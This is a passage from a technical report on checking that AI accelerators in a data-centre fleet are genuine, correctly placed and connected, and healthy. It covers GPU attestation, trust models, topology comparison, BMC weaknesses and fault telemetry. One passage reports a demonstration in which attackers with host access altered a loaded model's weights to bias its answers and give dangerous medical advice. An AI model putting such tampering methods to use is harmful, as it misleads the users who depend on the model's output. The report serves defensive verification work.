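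AMD advertises attestation but publishes much less about it. Its 2025 data sheet for the MI355X lists secure boot and "platform-level" DICE identity and attestation. Its brief on Helios, a rack of 72 MI455X GPUs, lists "device-level" DICE identity and attestation, plus runtime attestation (AMD, July 2026). Neither document explains the difference between the two levels. The difference could matter to an inventory, because an identity that covers a whole board of eight GPUs might not show which GPU a technician replaced. In *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, AMD goes further and promises continuous attestation "at every layer", again without describing a report or a verifier.

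AMD does publish such details for another product, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. AMD's *SPDM Attestation* describes the card's measurements and signed reference file. An operator could build a check from that kind of documentation, but not from the Instinct brochures.

Intel's guide to GPU attestation lists two supported models, NVIDIA's H100 and B200, but not Intel's own Gaudi accelerators. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes reports from AMD and Intel processors and from a virtual security module that Google manages. Google Cloud's verifier also accepts evidence from NVIDIA GPUs and switches. Neither document describes a report that a customer can obtain from a TPU, Google's own accelerator.

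| Accelerator | Documented | Undocumented in these sources |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA before Hopper | No evidence collection in the current kit | Any replacement for it |
| NVIDIA Hopper | Signed reports, manifests, local and remote verifiers | Whether the newest tools work on Hopper outside confidential mode |
| NVIDIA Blackwell | The same, with or without confidential mode | The inner workings of most of the measured firmware |
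| AMD Instinct MI350 series | Secure boot, DICE identity and attestation | Report contents, reference values, verifier |
| AMD Instinct MI455X | DICE identity and attestation, runtime attestation, memory and link encryption | Report contents, reference values, verifier, what runtime attestation measures |
| Intel Gaudi | Nothing | Device certificate, report, reference values, verifier |
| Google TPU | Nothing that customers can use | Device certificate, report, reference values, verifier |

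Chip makers may give large customers attestation material that they don't publish. A buyer of a chip that isn't in the table, such as Amazon's Trainium, can ask for a certificate for each device, a description of the attestation report, a list of reference values and a verifier that the buyer can run. Without all four, the buyer can't check the chip independently.

In the example fleet, the operator can plan to attest the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs, which make up 7,168 of the 8,192 accelerators. The firmware versions of the 1,024 AMD accelerators remain observed evidence until AMD supplies the missing pieces.

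### Whether attestation needs confidential mode

Blackwell GPUs can produce signed evidence without confidential mode. According to NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the Corelib library, Corelib collects the report, measurements and certificates directly from the GPU's firmware over SPDM. It requires administrator access to the server and version 1.1.0 (released in February 2026) or later of NVIDIA's development kit. A tenant without that access must rely on the operator to collect the evidence, but the operator can't alter it without invalidating the signature.

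It is less clear whether Hopper GPUs can be attested in normal operation, outside confidential mode. The older toolkit, described in NVIDIA's *Attestation*, required a confidential virtual machine (one whose memory the host cannot read) and a GPU that supports confidential mode. The newer kit has a general option outside that mode, but its guide lists the GPU requirement only as "a supported NVIDIA GPU", and Corelib supports only Blackwell. An operator with 4,096 Hopper GPUs should test one before planning to attest them all this way.

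Asad and Grunseid compared the same B200 server with the mode on and off. When running models, the server lost 30 to 40% of its performance with standard software and 1 to 3% with tuned software. On one GPU, software fixes and full use of CUDA graphs, which bundle many commands into one, cut the loss to under 1%. A large model lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and about 3% on eight.

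Most of the avoidable slowdown in confidential mode comes from sending commands rather than from arithmetic. The host sends each command over an encrypted channel, which raised the time per command from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that sends about 181 commands for each step of text generation. Each step took 2.41 times as long in confidential mode as without it when the program sent the commands one at a time, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them into a single graph.

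The mode also encrypts traffic between GPUs, which is harder to avoid, and the slowdown grows with the amount of data. That explains the 10 to 13% loss in training on eight GPUs. At that rate, training on all 3,072 Blackwell accelerators in the example fleet would lose the output of roughly 307 to 399 of them. The real loss could differ, because the tests ran on a single server and included no traffic between servers. They also did not measure how long attestation itself takes.

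An operator that only wants to identify its Blackwell chips and their firmware can therefore avoid these losses. A tenant that wants to keep its model secret from the operator needs the mode, because a signed report does not encrypt anything.

### Local and remote verifiers

The verifier can be a service run by the chip maker, a service from another company, or software on the relying party's own machine. By default, Intel Trust Authority combines the first two. It checks the evidence from Intel's host processor itself and forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA's remote service. NVIDIA returns a signed result, which Intel checks and includes in its own. If NVIDIA's service is unavailable, Intel issues no result. The nonce can also expire during a long delay, in which case the client has to start again.

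In the other mode, a verifier attached to Intel's service compares the GPU's measurements itself, so "local" means local to Intel rather than to the customer. This mode depends less on NVIDIA's servers at the moment of the check, but the verifier still fetches the manifests and revocation status from NVIDIA, and NVIDIA still decides which firmware counts as good.

In both modes, the relying party should read the whole result. In Intel's sample for a complete server, the GPUs pass, but the Intel processor has the status "OutOfDate" and six security advisories listed against it. A key server that reads only the GPU result would release the key to a machine with known weaknesses in its host processor.

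NVIDIA's kit also includes a verifier that anyone can run. If it runs on an ordinary server that the operator controls, an outsider who sees "pass" has to trust the operator that the result is real. Outsiders should either run the verifier inside a confidential virtual machine that they have already checked or take the signed evidence away and check it elsewhere.

Running the check locally may also reduce what NVIDIA learns. Under NVIDIA's terms for confidential computing, last modified in September 2026, its attestation services may collect the customer's IP address and the certificates that uniquely identify each GPU. A company that sends evidence from its whole fleet to the remote service therefore tells NVIDIA a lot about which chips are active and which networks they use. The terms also require a paid licence for commercial use, but development use is free.

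Companies can cache the manifests and revocation data to protect themselves from outages, but a copy made yesterday will not show that NVIDIA revoked a certificate this morning. Under NVIDIA's terms, a provider that caches this material for its customers must publish how often it does so. It also may not stop those customers from using NVIDIA's services directly, so a tenant who distrusts the provider's cache can bypass it.

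### Whom the relying party has to trust

Spina and colleagues, in the framework they wrote at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, name three types of trust anchor. Each describes who stands between the chip and the relying party:

| Type | Whom the relying party trusts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A: silicon-rooted | The chip maker's certificates | A report taken directly from an AMD or Intel processor in Google Cloud |
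| B: provider-mediated | The chip maker's certificates and the cloud provider that checks or signs the evidence | A report from Google's virtual security module |
| C: vendor-service-mediated | The chip maker's certificates and the chip maker as the operator of a live service | A result from NVIDIA's remote service |

One server may use several of these types. For example, a tenant may verify the host processor through type A and the GPU through type C. Spina and colleagues don't rank the types, but they require each result to show which types it relies on, so that the relying party can apply its own policy.

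The choice depends on whom the relying party is worried about. An AI developer that wants to protect its model from its cloud provider gains little from type B, because the provider would be checking itself. Type B may be adequate for a company that already trusts the provider with its data.

Real arrangements don't always fit the table. A tenant that verifies an NVIDIA GPU locally doesn't use the service that issues verdicts but still depends on live services for revocation and manifests, so it falls between A and C. If the tenant uses Intel Trust Authority for the same GPU, it also has to trust Intel to operate the verifier, although Intel neither made the GPU nor runs the cloud.

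The types also overlap when a cloud provider makes its own accelerators. Trusted Computing Group's *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026) points out that a chip maker and a cloud operator are less likely to collude against a customer if they are separate companies. Google both makes TPUs and operates the cloud they run in, so even a type A report from a TPU, if Google offered one, would require the customer to trust Google in both roles.

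### What a pass supports

A pass on an NVIDIA GPU supports three narrow claims: when the device signed the nonce, it held a key that NVIDIA had certified for a genuine GPU; NVIDIA's revocation service listed every certificate in the chain as good; and the measurements matched NVIDIA's manifests for the driver and VBIOS versions in the report. The verdict also includes whether secure boot was on and debugging was off.

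A pass alone does not show that a GPU's memory is protected, because Blackwell GPUs can now be attested outside confidential mode. Spina and colleagues list the mode among the contents of a GPU's report, but NVIDIA's current list of verdict fields has no separate entry for it. The relying party therefore has to find out how its verifier establishes the mode and require that check as well.

An attestation result also becomes outdated. Intel's sample result expires five minutes after Intel issues it, and how often to repeat the check is a separate decision. A valid report also doesn't show that the GPU is in the server that forwarded it. Confirming that requires further evidence.

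Firmware can pass attestation and still have flaws. The verifier fetches the manifest for whichever version the GPU reports, so an old release with a known vulnerability can match its own manifest. Spina and colleagues therefore want the relying party to set a minimum version. NVIDIA also blocks some downgrades itself. According to its *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a confidential Hopper system on firmware 1.8.0 or later can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. This restriction doesn't protect a machine that never received 1.8.0.

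Current firmware can have weaknesses too. Gu and colleagues examined an H100 in confidential mode and found that it encrypted the contents of commands between the driver and the GPU but left most of the accompanying data readable. A malicious host could watch the pattern of commands and might reorder, repeat or drop some of them. The researchers also scanned the GPU's 16 MB register space, through which a host can normally inspect and control the chip. Confidential mode hid nearly all of it, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and NVIDIA has not published what those locations do. None of this would make attestation fail, because the GPU was running the firmware NVIDIA intended. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA.

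The attestation report covers the GPU's firmware and configuration but not its workload, so a GPU running a stolen model passes just as one running a hospital's model does.

Passing attestation is weak evidence that the hardware is sound. A chip can return the correct hashes while it overheats or produces wrong answers. With a recent driver, the Hopper GPUs repaired by disabling a memory channel can pass, as can GPUs that never needed the repair.

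### What a matching hash means

A measurement that matches its reference value identifies the software but doesn't show that the software is safe. The Trusted Computing Group argues that a hash is meaningful only when tied to something such as an audit. It worries mainly that a government could force a cloud provider to install a compromised build. The provider could publish that build's hash as the expected value, and every machine would pass.

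The group proposes two remedies. One is a single trusted audit of each piece of software that all of a vendor's customers can rely on, since they can't each audit everything. The other is to publish the software in an open repository and record each release in a transparency log, a public list that the operator can add to but can't otherwise change without being detected. A customer can then check that the hash of the software on its machine appears in the log.

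The log keeps an operator from quietly giving one customer a malicious version and later denying that it existed, but, as the group concedes, it doesn't ensure that anyone has examined the software. This works best for software that outsiders can read. With NVIDIA's closed GPU firmware, a published file would help specialists who can reverse-engineer it, but most customers would still depend on an audit. The auditor would need access to NVIDIA's source code and some way to confirm that firmware built from it matches the hash in the manifest.

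### Counterfeit and relabelled chips

Device certificates are best at catching counterfeits. The Trusted Computing Group notes that long supply chains give sellers chances to slip in fake parts. A counterfeiter can copy a label and serial number, and can alter what a chip reports to ordinary software. But the counterfeiter can't produce a valid signature without a key that the maker has certified, so the verifier will reject the chip at the certificate check.

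A relabelled chip is a real chip sold as a better one. If it is an NVIDIA GPU from before Hopper, the current kit can't obtain a report from it, which is a reason to refuse something sold as a B200. If it is a newer GPU, the signed model field should reveal the generation, but it may not distinguish every product. Intel's guide lists the B200 as supported, but its sample verdict gives the model as "GB100", the name of the chip design. Two products that share a design could look the same in that field, so the buyer should also check the VBIOS version and the memory size.

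A stolen GPU, or a worn one sold as new, will still pass attestation because it has its original key and certificate. The certificate helps with theft only if NVIDIA revokes it or the buyer can compare the identifier with a list of missing chips. The device certificate in Intel's sample is valid until the year 9999, so expiry won't stop a missing chip from passing.

A more capable attacker might extract the key from one genuine GPU and use it in many fakes. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA's threat model excludes physical attacks that open the chip's package, and that opening it could easily destroy the chip. If the attack succeeded, each fake would pass when checked alone, but the same device identifier would appear in several places at once. An inventory system can detect this if it keeps every identifier and rejects duplicates. Two buyers with one fake each would not notice unless they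 compared their lists or used the same remote service.

Factories can make more chips than the designer ordered. Partly to deal with this, AMD's *Why Device Provenance Matters* describes signed records that trace a device from the handover of its design to finished silicon. The records stop there, so they don't cover what happens to the chip later in a warehouse or at a reseller.

The best time to check for all of these problems is on delivery, before the buyer pays or puts the server into service. When the manufacturer replaced a tray of eight GPUs in the example fleet, the operator could have attested all eight that day and stored their identifiers with the board serial numbers. The fans, cables and power supplies that came with them have no comparable certificates, so the operator depends on the supplier and physical inspection to verify them.

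## Checking that the chips sit in the recorded server and are connected as recorded

Suppose a tenant rents a whole Hopper server from the example fleet and receives eight valid GPU reports. The reports show that eight genuine GPUs with approved firmware answered the request. But three of those GPUs could be in the server below the rented one. Even if all eight are in the right server, some of the fast links between them could be down, or two of the GPUs could be working for another customer. The verifier needs other evidence to rule out these possibilities.

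### Writing down what should be connected

The usual way to record connections is a graph, which lists the devices and the links between them. In an eight-GPU Hopper server, each GPU connects to all four NVSwitches, so there are 32 GPU–switch pairs. A pair can have several physical links, so the record should give the number of links for each pair. It should also show which network card and host processor serve each GPU.

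If E is the set of expected links and O is the set that software observes, the comparison takes two subtractions:

missing links = E − O

unexpected links = O − E

Each device in the graph needs two labels, its position ("GPU 5") and its own identifier. Comparing positions shows whether the server's layout matches the record. A server with the right layout can still contain the wrong devices, so the check has to compare identifiers too.

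The positions come from the manufacturer's design, and the identifiers from the reports that the operator collected on delivery. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has a row for the GPUs' model, number, firmware, confidential mode and topology, with a column for the evidence and the organisation responsible for it. For larger systems, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* gives expected totals, such as 18 compute trays and 36 processors in one GB300 NVL72 rack. If the operator skips the design documents and saves whatever the software finds on the first day, a cable that someone plugged in wrongly during installation becomes part of the expected state, and the comparison will pass until somebody fixes the cable.

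### Three changes to one server

Take one Hopper server whose record is correct, and change one thing at a time.

First, suppose one of the links between GPU 5 and switch 2 goes down. Every device still has its approved firmware, so all the signed reports pass. Only the link comparison can detect the loss, and only if the record states how many links connect the two. A check that tests only whether GPU 5 can reach switch 2 will pass as long as one link between them works. The comparison doesn't show whether a fault or a person caused the loss.

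Next, a technician replaces GPU 3 with a genuine GPU of the same model from another server. The new GPU passes attestation, and the graph has the same shape as before. But the new GPU's identifier doesn't match the one recorded for this server, and the inventory lists it elsewhere.

Finally, someone substitutes switch 1. If the new switch is genuine and has approved firmware, the result is the same as for the GPU, and the operator will notice the swap only if it also recorded the switches' identifiers. If the switch has altered firmware, its own report fails. A verifier that checks only GPUs misses both cases.

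| Change | GPU reports | Switch reports | Link comparison | Identifier comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link down | Pass | Pass | One link missing | Match |
| Genuine replacement GPU | Pass | Pass | Match | Unexpected GPU |
| Genuine replacement switch | Pass | Pass | Match | Unexpected switch |
| Altered firmware on the original switch | Pass | Fail | Match | Match |

The number of devices needs its own check. The forum post *Only 4/8 GPUs can be initialized with AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA PPCIe* describes a virtual machine that was assigned eight H20 GPUs and four switches but could start only four of the GPUs. The configuration file matched what the user had assigned but didn't show that four GPUs had failed to start. A missing device isn't proof of tampering. According to NVIDIA (2025), release 1.6.0 of the Hopper firmware made a GPU or switch more likely to drop off the PCIe bus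 when the power was cycled, and release 1.7.0 fixed the problem.

### Which parts of the graph carry a signature

Attestation covers the devices in the graph much better than the links between them:

| Fact | Usual source | Signed by a device? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and firmware of each GPU | GPU report | Yes |
| Identity and firmware of each NVSwitch | Switch report | Yes, where the switch supports it |
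| NVLink connections | Driver, switch software or NVIDIA's topology check | Treat as unsigned unless the tool's code shows otherwise |
| Which network card serves which GPU | Host operating system | No |
| Cables between servers | Network switches' records of their neighbours | No |
| Slot, server and rack | BMC, or a person with a scanner | No |
| Which tenant has the GPU | Virtualisation software or scheduler | No |

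Someone who controls the host can therefore alter most of the graph without invalidating a signature. The operator can still use these readings to find its own mistakes. A tenant who distrusts the operator should rely on them less, or add a test that is hard to fake. For example, a program that moves data among all eight GPUs at full speed will run slowly if three of them are in another server.

The third row is uncertain because NVIDIA's outline of the procedure for its multi-GPU Hopper tool doesn't specify whether the topology check reads signed fields or what the driver reports. The check follows the switch attestation and is meant to confirm that the devices are "securely connected in the expected configuration". The tool is open source, so a relying party that depends on the answer can read the code.

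### What Protected PCIe requires

That tool is part of Protected PCIe, NVIDIA's way of protecting a whole Hopper server for one tenant. In ordinary confidential mode on Hopper, the links and switches between GPUs are outside the trusted area. According to NVIDIA's *Protected PCIE Verifier (1.x version)*, a GPU has to encrypt data before sending it over NVLink, and the receiving GPU has to decrypt it, which can slow some jobs down. Protected PCIe extends the trusted area to NVLink, so GPUs exchange data unencrypted. Traffic between the GPUs and the host processor stays encrypted.

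The tenant can trust the switches only if nobody else can use them. NVIDIA therefore supports only assigning all eight GPUs and all four switches of an air-cooled server to a single confidential virtual machine. The host needs an Intel or AMD processor with a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the GPUs need firmware 1.8.0 or later. Operators can't mix modes, so a server with seven GPUs in Protected PCIe and one in ordinary confidential mode is invalid.

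This rule helps show whether a tenant shares the server's GPUs with another customer. If the verifier runs inside the tenant's virtual machine and finds all eight GPUs and all four switches there, no GPU is left for anyone else.

The sample run in NVIDIA's *Hopper Multi-GPU (PPCIE) Attestation Example* goes as follows:

1. The tool counts eight GPUs and four switches.
2. It generates a nonce, collects a report from every GPU and attests all eight.
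3. It generates a second nonce and does the same for the four switches.
4. It sets the GPUs to "ready".
5. It prints a status for each of five stages: preliminary checks on the GPUs, preliminary checks on the switches, GPU attestation, switch attestation and topology.

NVIDIA doesn't let users change the tool's rules. An operator that wants to compare identifiers with its inventory has to do so separately, before sending any work, because the tool will already have marked the GPUs as ready.

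The mode has weaknesses that a pass doesn't reveal. A reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could expose data on NVLink, though equipment to decode the proprietary link may be hard to get. The mode also can't replace its encryption keys while the virtual machine is running. An attacker with high-level access could record encrypted traffic for as long as the machine stays up and try to break it later, so NVIDIA tells users who want new keys to shut the virtual machine down and launch it again.

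Protected PCIe exists only for Hopper. In the example fleet, it could cover the 512 Hopper servers if they are the supported air-cooled type, but none of the 384 Blackwell or 128 AMD servers.

### Network cards and racks

Besides the server's own switches, NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists five networking products that can sign reports: the ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8 and ConnectX-9 network cards, the BlueField-3 and the NVLink 6 switch chip. NVIDIA publishes reference values in a standard format so that other organisations can build their own verifiers.

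Those values don't cover all of the ConnectX-9's measurements, and NVIDIA marks which ones are in the reference file. A verifier can record the others and watch for changes, but it has no official values to compare them with. A BlueField card needs two separate checks because, according to NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish*, one security chip holds the measurements for the processors and network parts and another holds those for the card's BMC.

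In a rack-scale system, the parts are spread over many trays. NVIDIA defines a compute tray as the part that combines processors, GPUs and network devices, and a switch tray as the part that connects GPUs to each other. A verifier has to assemble a compute tray's evidence from the reports of the devices in it. For the GB200 switch tray, NVIDIA lists everything that signs:

| Signer | What the report covers |
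|---|---|
| Security chip for the BMC | BMC firmware |
| Security chip for the FPGA (a reprogrammable logic chip) | The FPGA's configuration |
| Security chip for the tray's processor | The processor's start-up firmware |
| Security chip for each of two NVSwitches | NVSwitch firmware |
| Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate chip for measurements | The programs that start the tray's operating system, and some start-up settings |

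The external verifier reaches the first four kinds of signer through the tray's BMC. It logs in, sends a nonce and requests all measurements. The BMC forwards the request, and the verifier retrieves the signed result when the task is finished. The TPM's report travels over a separate management network, so a verifier connected only to the BMC won't receive it. The verifier can also collect the security chips' reports through the tray's operating system. On that route the nonce is optional, and if the request omits it, the BMC generates one. The signature is still valid in that case, but the verifier is no longer protected against replay.

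Both NVSwitches in a tray share one set of reference values because NVIDIA expects them to run the same firmware except for short periods during an update. An alert for mismatched versions should therefore allow a limited time for the update to finish. If the mismatch is still there the next day, the update probably failed halfway.

These checks don't cover cables, so a rack can pass them all with two cables swapped. The operator still has to compare the links with the recorded graph.

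### The management controller and the rest of the host

A GPU's report also leaves out most of the server around it, including the BMC, the host's start-up firmware, the operating system, the drives and the network cards. The BMC is the most worrying omission because it can control the whole machine. NVIDIA warns that BMCs often run outside normal security monitoring and that an intruder who takes one over can gain lasting access to the systems it controls.

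In August 2026, TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported that the security company runZero had found more than a dozen new flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from makers including HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro. runZero's scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet and another 120,000 on internal networks. *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), runZero's account published in September, describes flaws in OpenBMC, an open-source BMC system, that let attackers bypass the login or gain extra privileges.

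A compromised BMC can't forge the signed reports that pass through it, but it can falsify unsigned readings, including the slot and serial numbers that an inventory takes from it. Where the hardware allows it, an operator should therefore attest the BMC before relying on the component locations it reports.

On 29 October 2026 the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of what an attacker could do from these neglected parts. Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (2026) presents it as joint work with NVIDIA. A Taiwanese news report, *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), describes two examples. In one, the researchers remotely altered a model's weights so that it gave a higher probability of China invading Taiwan. In the other, an altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. The attack took less than a minute, and users saw no sign of it.

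The method works because a model is usually checked before it is loaded. Once the weights are in host or GPU memory, a part of the system with enough privileges can change them. Eclypsium's report, quoted in International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026), calls the result an "integrity gap" between the file that passed the check and the model that runs. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, adds that the easiest target is the host, including its operating system and graphics drivers. GPU attestation doesn't cover the workload, so it wouldn't detect altered weights.

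Eclypsium has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it sells a platform for verifying AI hardware, including GPUs and BMCs. It also belongs to NVIDIA's programme for startups. However, according to 何, two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings. NVIDIA replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this route. Eclypsium and NVIDIA can both be right, because the protections help only on machines where the operator has turned them on. That is a good reason to record those settings in the expected configuration and check them. The attacker also needs privileged access first, so the one-minute figure presumably leaves out the time needed to get it.

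### Binding the processor's report to the GPU's

A tenant who wants to keep its model secret needs reports from both the host processor and the GPUs. If the verifier checks them separately, a dishonest operator could combine a processor report from one machine with GPU reports from another.

One remedy is to derive the nonces from the same inputs. The relying party chooses a random number N. The confidential virtual machine creates a new key pair for this request and sends its public key, K. With H as a hash function:

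processor nonce = H("processor", N, K)

GPU nonce = H("GPU", N, K)

The verifier knows N and K, so it can calculate both values and compare them with those in the reports. If the operator submits a GPU report that another machine obtained for its own request, N or K will differ and the check will fail. When everything matches, the relying party encrypts the model's decryption key with K, so only the virtual machine covered by the processor's report can read it. NVIDIA's sample run for Protected PCIe does less, since it uses unrelated nonces for the GPUs and the switches.

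Shared inputs tie the reports to one request, which is slightly weaker than tying them to one machine. While the request is open, the operator could forward the GPU nonce to a GPU elsewhere, and that GPU would sign it. To prevent this, software inside the confidential virtual machine should collect the GPU report over the same encrypted session it uses to send data to the GPU. The processor's report must also show that nobody has altered that software. The relying party then knows which GPU will receive the model, even if it can't tell which slot the GPU is in.

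In *ENCLAVEX*, Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) built a similar system with Intel processors and NVIDIA H200 GPUs. A module in the virtual machine's operating system uses the GPU driver to attest the GPUs. The virtual machine then sends their reports and its own to a single service, which also checks a hash of the application before releasing any keys. The researchers added the hash check because a Kubernetes administrator can open a session inside a running confidential virtual machine, which would otherwise expose the machine's secrets.

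All of this relies on the processor's report being genuine. TEE.fail, published in October 2025, showed that when a GPU's report isn't bound to its host, a valid report can make an unprotected machine look protected. TEE.fail also covered attacks on the processors themselves, and anyone who can forge a processor's report can also calculate the right nonces.

Intel's response, *TEE.fail* (2025), lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors among the affected platforms. Intel still considers physical attacks of this kind out of scope. Schambach and colleagues tested their system on Xeon 6 processors and assume an attacker who can physically probe memory, so they promise more protection than Intel does.

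Intel's position is reasonable for a company that runs its own servers in a locked building and worries about intruders on the network. It is much less reasonable for a tenant or a regulator, because the operator they are checking owns the building and can open the servers. Attestation still protects them from the operator's remote staff and malicious software. To protect themselves from the operator itself, they also need physical evidence from seals, cameras or surprise inspections, or a data centre run by somebody else.

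### Topology certificates without a vendor's key

The timing program by Alpay and Alpay, described earlier as a test for tenants who doubt their provider, is part of a larger June 2026 proposal for "topology certificates". These certificates describe the layout inside one chip, so they can't show how eight GPUs connect to each other.

The program summarizes the memory delays of all the GPU's processing units, then hashes the summary together with its own code, its settings and some network measurements. A verifier doesn't need a GPU to check the resulting certificate.

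The certificate supports three claims, which Alpay and Alpay tested on five rented GPUs: a V100, an H200, an RTX 5090, an RTX PRO 6000 and a B200.

The first is that the tenant still has the same chip as before. The RTX 5090's delays barely changed during six hours at full load, typically varying by 0.09 clock cycles. A classifier sorted the delay patterns of 358 processing units from the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, and assigned every one to the correct chip. This was an easy test, because the two GPUs are different products with different numbers of processing units. A dishonest provider would be more likely to swap one B200 for another, and for chips of the same model Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research by others.

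The second claim is that the chip is of the advertised type. The patterns described earlier support it, but they come from one V100, one H200 and one B200, so the experiment gives no error rate.

The third is a rough location, based on how quickly signals travel between the machine and computers in known places, called landmarks. Results from 168 landmarks placed the B200 within 44 km of its claimed site, and the method rejected all 11 false sites. The analysis discarded the result from a 169th landmark, which reported an impossible time. For the V100 the margin was 270 km. A coarser version with 30 landmarks accepted Reykjavik as well as the claimed site in Sofia. The operator can add delay but can't make signals travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the machine is near a landmark, but a slow reply doesn't show that it is far away.

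An operator might try to cheat by relaying the network test through a machine in an approved place. Alpay and Alpay argue that the other machine's GPU would have the wrong pattern of delays. This defense works against a relay that has to run the program on its own GPU. But no key inside the GPU signs the timings, so an operator who can alter the program's output could send back a saved copy of the right pattern. Alpay and Alpay acknowledge that the method isn't tamper-proof.

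The program is written in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, so it can't run on the example fleet's 1,024 AMD accelerators. The operator needs the certificates most for those accelerators, because they have no documented attestation path.

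## Checking that accelerators are healthy

An accelerator can be in its recorded slot and run approved firmware while it overheats, slows down or produces wrong results. Operators learn about most of these faults from telemetry, the readings that software collects from a running device. In a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs, *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) counts 54 kinds of reading, including temperature, power, clock speed, link throughput and memory errors. The cluster's maintenance tickets often had causes outside the GPU. Software accounted for 46% of them and the building or environment for 13%, while hardware accounted for 41%.

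### What the readings indicate

GPU memory can store extra bits alongside the data as an error-correcting code (ECC), which typically lets the hardware repair one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu et al., 2026) describes how NVIDIA workstation cards of the Ampere generation, which preceded Hopper, handle these errors. After a corrected error, the GPU adds one to a counter and carries on. After an uncorrected error, it stops every running program and needs a reset, during which it permanently replaces the faulty row of memory cells with a spare. When the spares run out, it sets a flag that qualifies the card for return to the manufacturer. If three or more bits flip in one block, the hardware may apply the wrong correction and report no error.

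Data-centre GPUs from the A100 onwards can often confine an uncorrected memory error to the program that hit it and stop using the affected page of memory, without resetting the whole GPU. For inventory purposes, a single corrected error is routine, a rising count is a reason to investigate, and a failed attempt to replace a faulty memory row is a reason to remove the chip.

NVIDIA's driver reports other faults as numbered codes called XIDs. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), a report from a company that makes software for AI clusters, lists the codes that appeared on 504 B200 GPUs:

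| XID code | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The GPU has fallen off the bus | Restart the server |
| 119 | The GPU's management processor did not reply in time | Reset the GPU |
| 145, 149 | Fault on an NVLink connection | Reset the GPU |
| 94 | Memory error confined to one program | Restart the program |
| 31 | A program's memory access failed | Restart the program |
| 43 | The GPU stopped processing a program | Restart the program |

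Some faults produce no error code. If a PCIe link drops to a lower speed, for example, the only symptom is lost bandwidth. The GPU driver can't detect faults in network cards or optical cables, so the operator has to monitor them separately.

A GPU that gets too hot or reaches its power limit lowers its clock speed, or throttles. Its results are still correct, but they arrive late. This matters most in training, where thousands of GPUs wait for one another at every step. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times a server was kept out of a job, and slowness was a recurring reason. Operators noticed the slowness only by comparing the speed of one job with the next.

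*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a faster method used at Meta. Meta's software measures how long each GPU spends in the exchanges that all the GPUs must join. The GPU that spends the least time there is usually the one causing the delay, because it arrives last. When a job hangs completely, the same tool identifies the GPU that the others are waiting for. Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 such failures, and the tool identified the right server in 97.8% of them.

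Telemetry is less useful for predicting failures. Lablup compared 751 metrics before ten GPU failures and found none that stood out across all types of failure. In *Don't Predict, Prioritize*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2026) argue against trying to forecast exactly when a GPU will fail. The ByteDance researchers try to give warning of only four kinds of fault, including overheating and failed row replacement. An operator can reasonably use the readings to decide which chips to inspect first, but normal readings don't guarantee that a chip will last the month.

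### Health readings have no signature

Most of these readings reach the inventory through the host. XID codes, for example, come from the operating system's log. The GPU doesn't normally sign the readings, so someone who controls the host can delete a code, freeze a counter or invent a fault.

A dishonest provider might hide errors to keep charging for a failing GPU, and a thief might fake them so that the owner writes off a healthy chip and sends it out for repair. Reading the same error data through the baseboard management controller (BMC) helps only if the attacker doesn't control the BMC too.

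Attestation doesn't show whether a GPU is healthy, because a GPU that computes wrongly can pass it and a working GPU with an outdated driver can fail it. An operator needs both attestation and health-check results, and the inventory should store them separately.

A tenant who distrusts the host's readings can run a calculation with a known answer on the GPU and check the result. If the tenant does this from inside a confidential virtual machine, the host can't change the result without being detected. The test covers only the calculations the tenant tries, but it doesn't depend on the operator reporting error counts honestly.

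### Passive monitoring and active tests

Reading counters is passive monitoring. It adds little load and can run all the time, but it finds only the faults that the hardware detects. An active test runs a workload on the chip and checks the result or the speed, usually while the chip is out of service. Operators run these tests before putting a server into service, a step called burn-in, and again when they suspect a fault.

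Thorough active tests are slow. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics typically needs several hours for a GPU, and that finding one faulty GPU in a cluster can take more than eight hours. If the operator of the example fleet allows eight hours per chip, testing every chip once a quarter would use a manageable 0.4% or so of the fleet's time, but weekly tests would use nearly 5%.

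The tests also miss many faults. Lei and colleagues studied eight servers that had returned wrong results in training, and the vendor's thorough diagnostics found the fault in only two. All eight had passed stress tests before entering service, so the sample excluded the faults that are easiest to detect. An earlier production study that they cite reported a detection rate of about 70%.

*GUARD*, which describes a system for managing the health of training clusters, notes that burn-in and communication tests also often miss slow GPUs, because they mostly check whether a GPU works at all. The system therefore monitors performance during training and separately tests each server offline.

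### Chips that return wrong answers

The hardest fault to find is silent data corruption, in which a chip returns a wrong result and reports no error. ECC helps little because it protects data in memory, not the chip's arithmetic. Lei and colleagues studied a faulty GPU performing a matrix multiplication whose correct result was −8.58 × 10²⁰. The GPU occasionally returned a value near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. When they trained a small model on this GPU 50 times with identical settings, only one run went visibly wrong.

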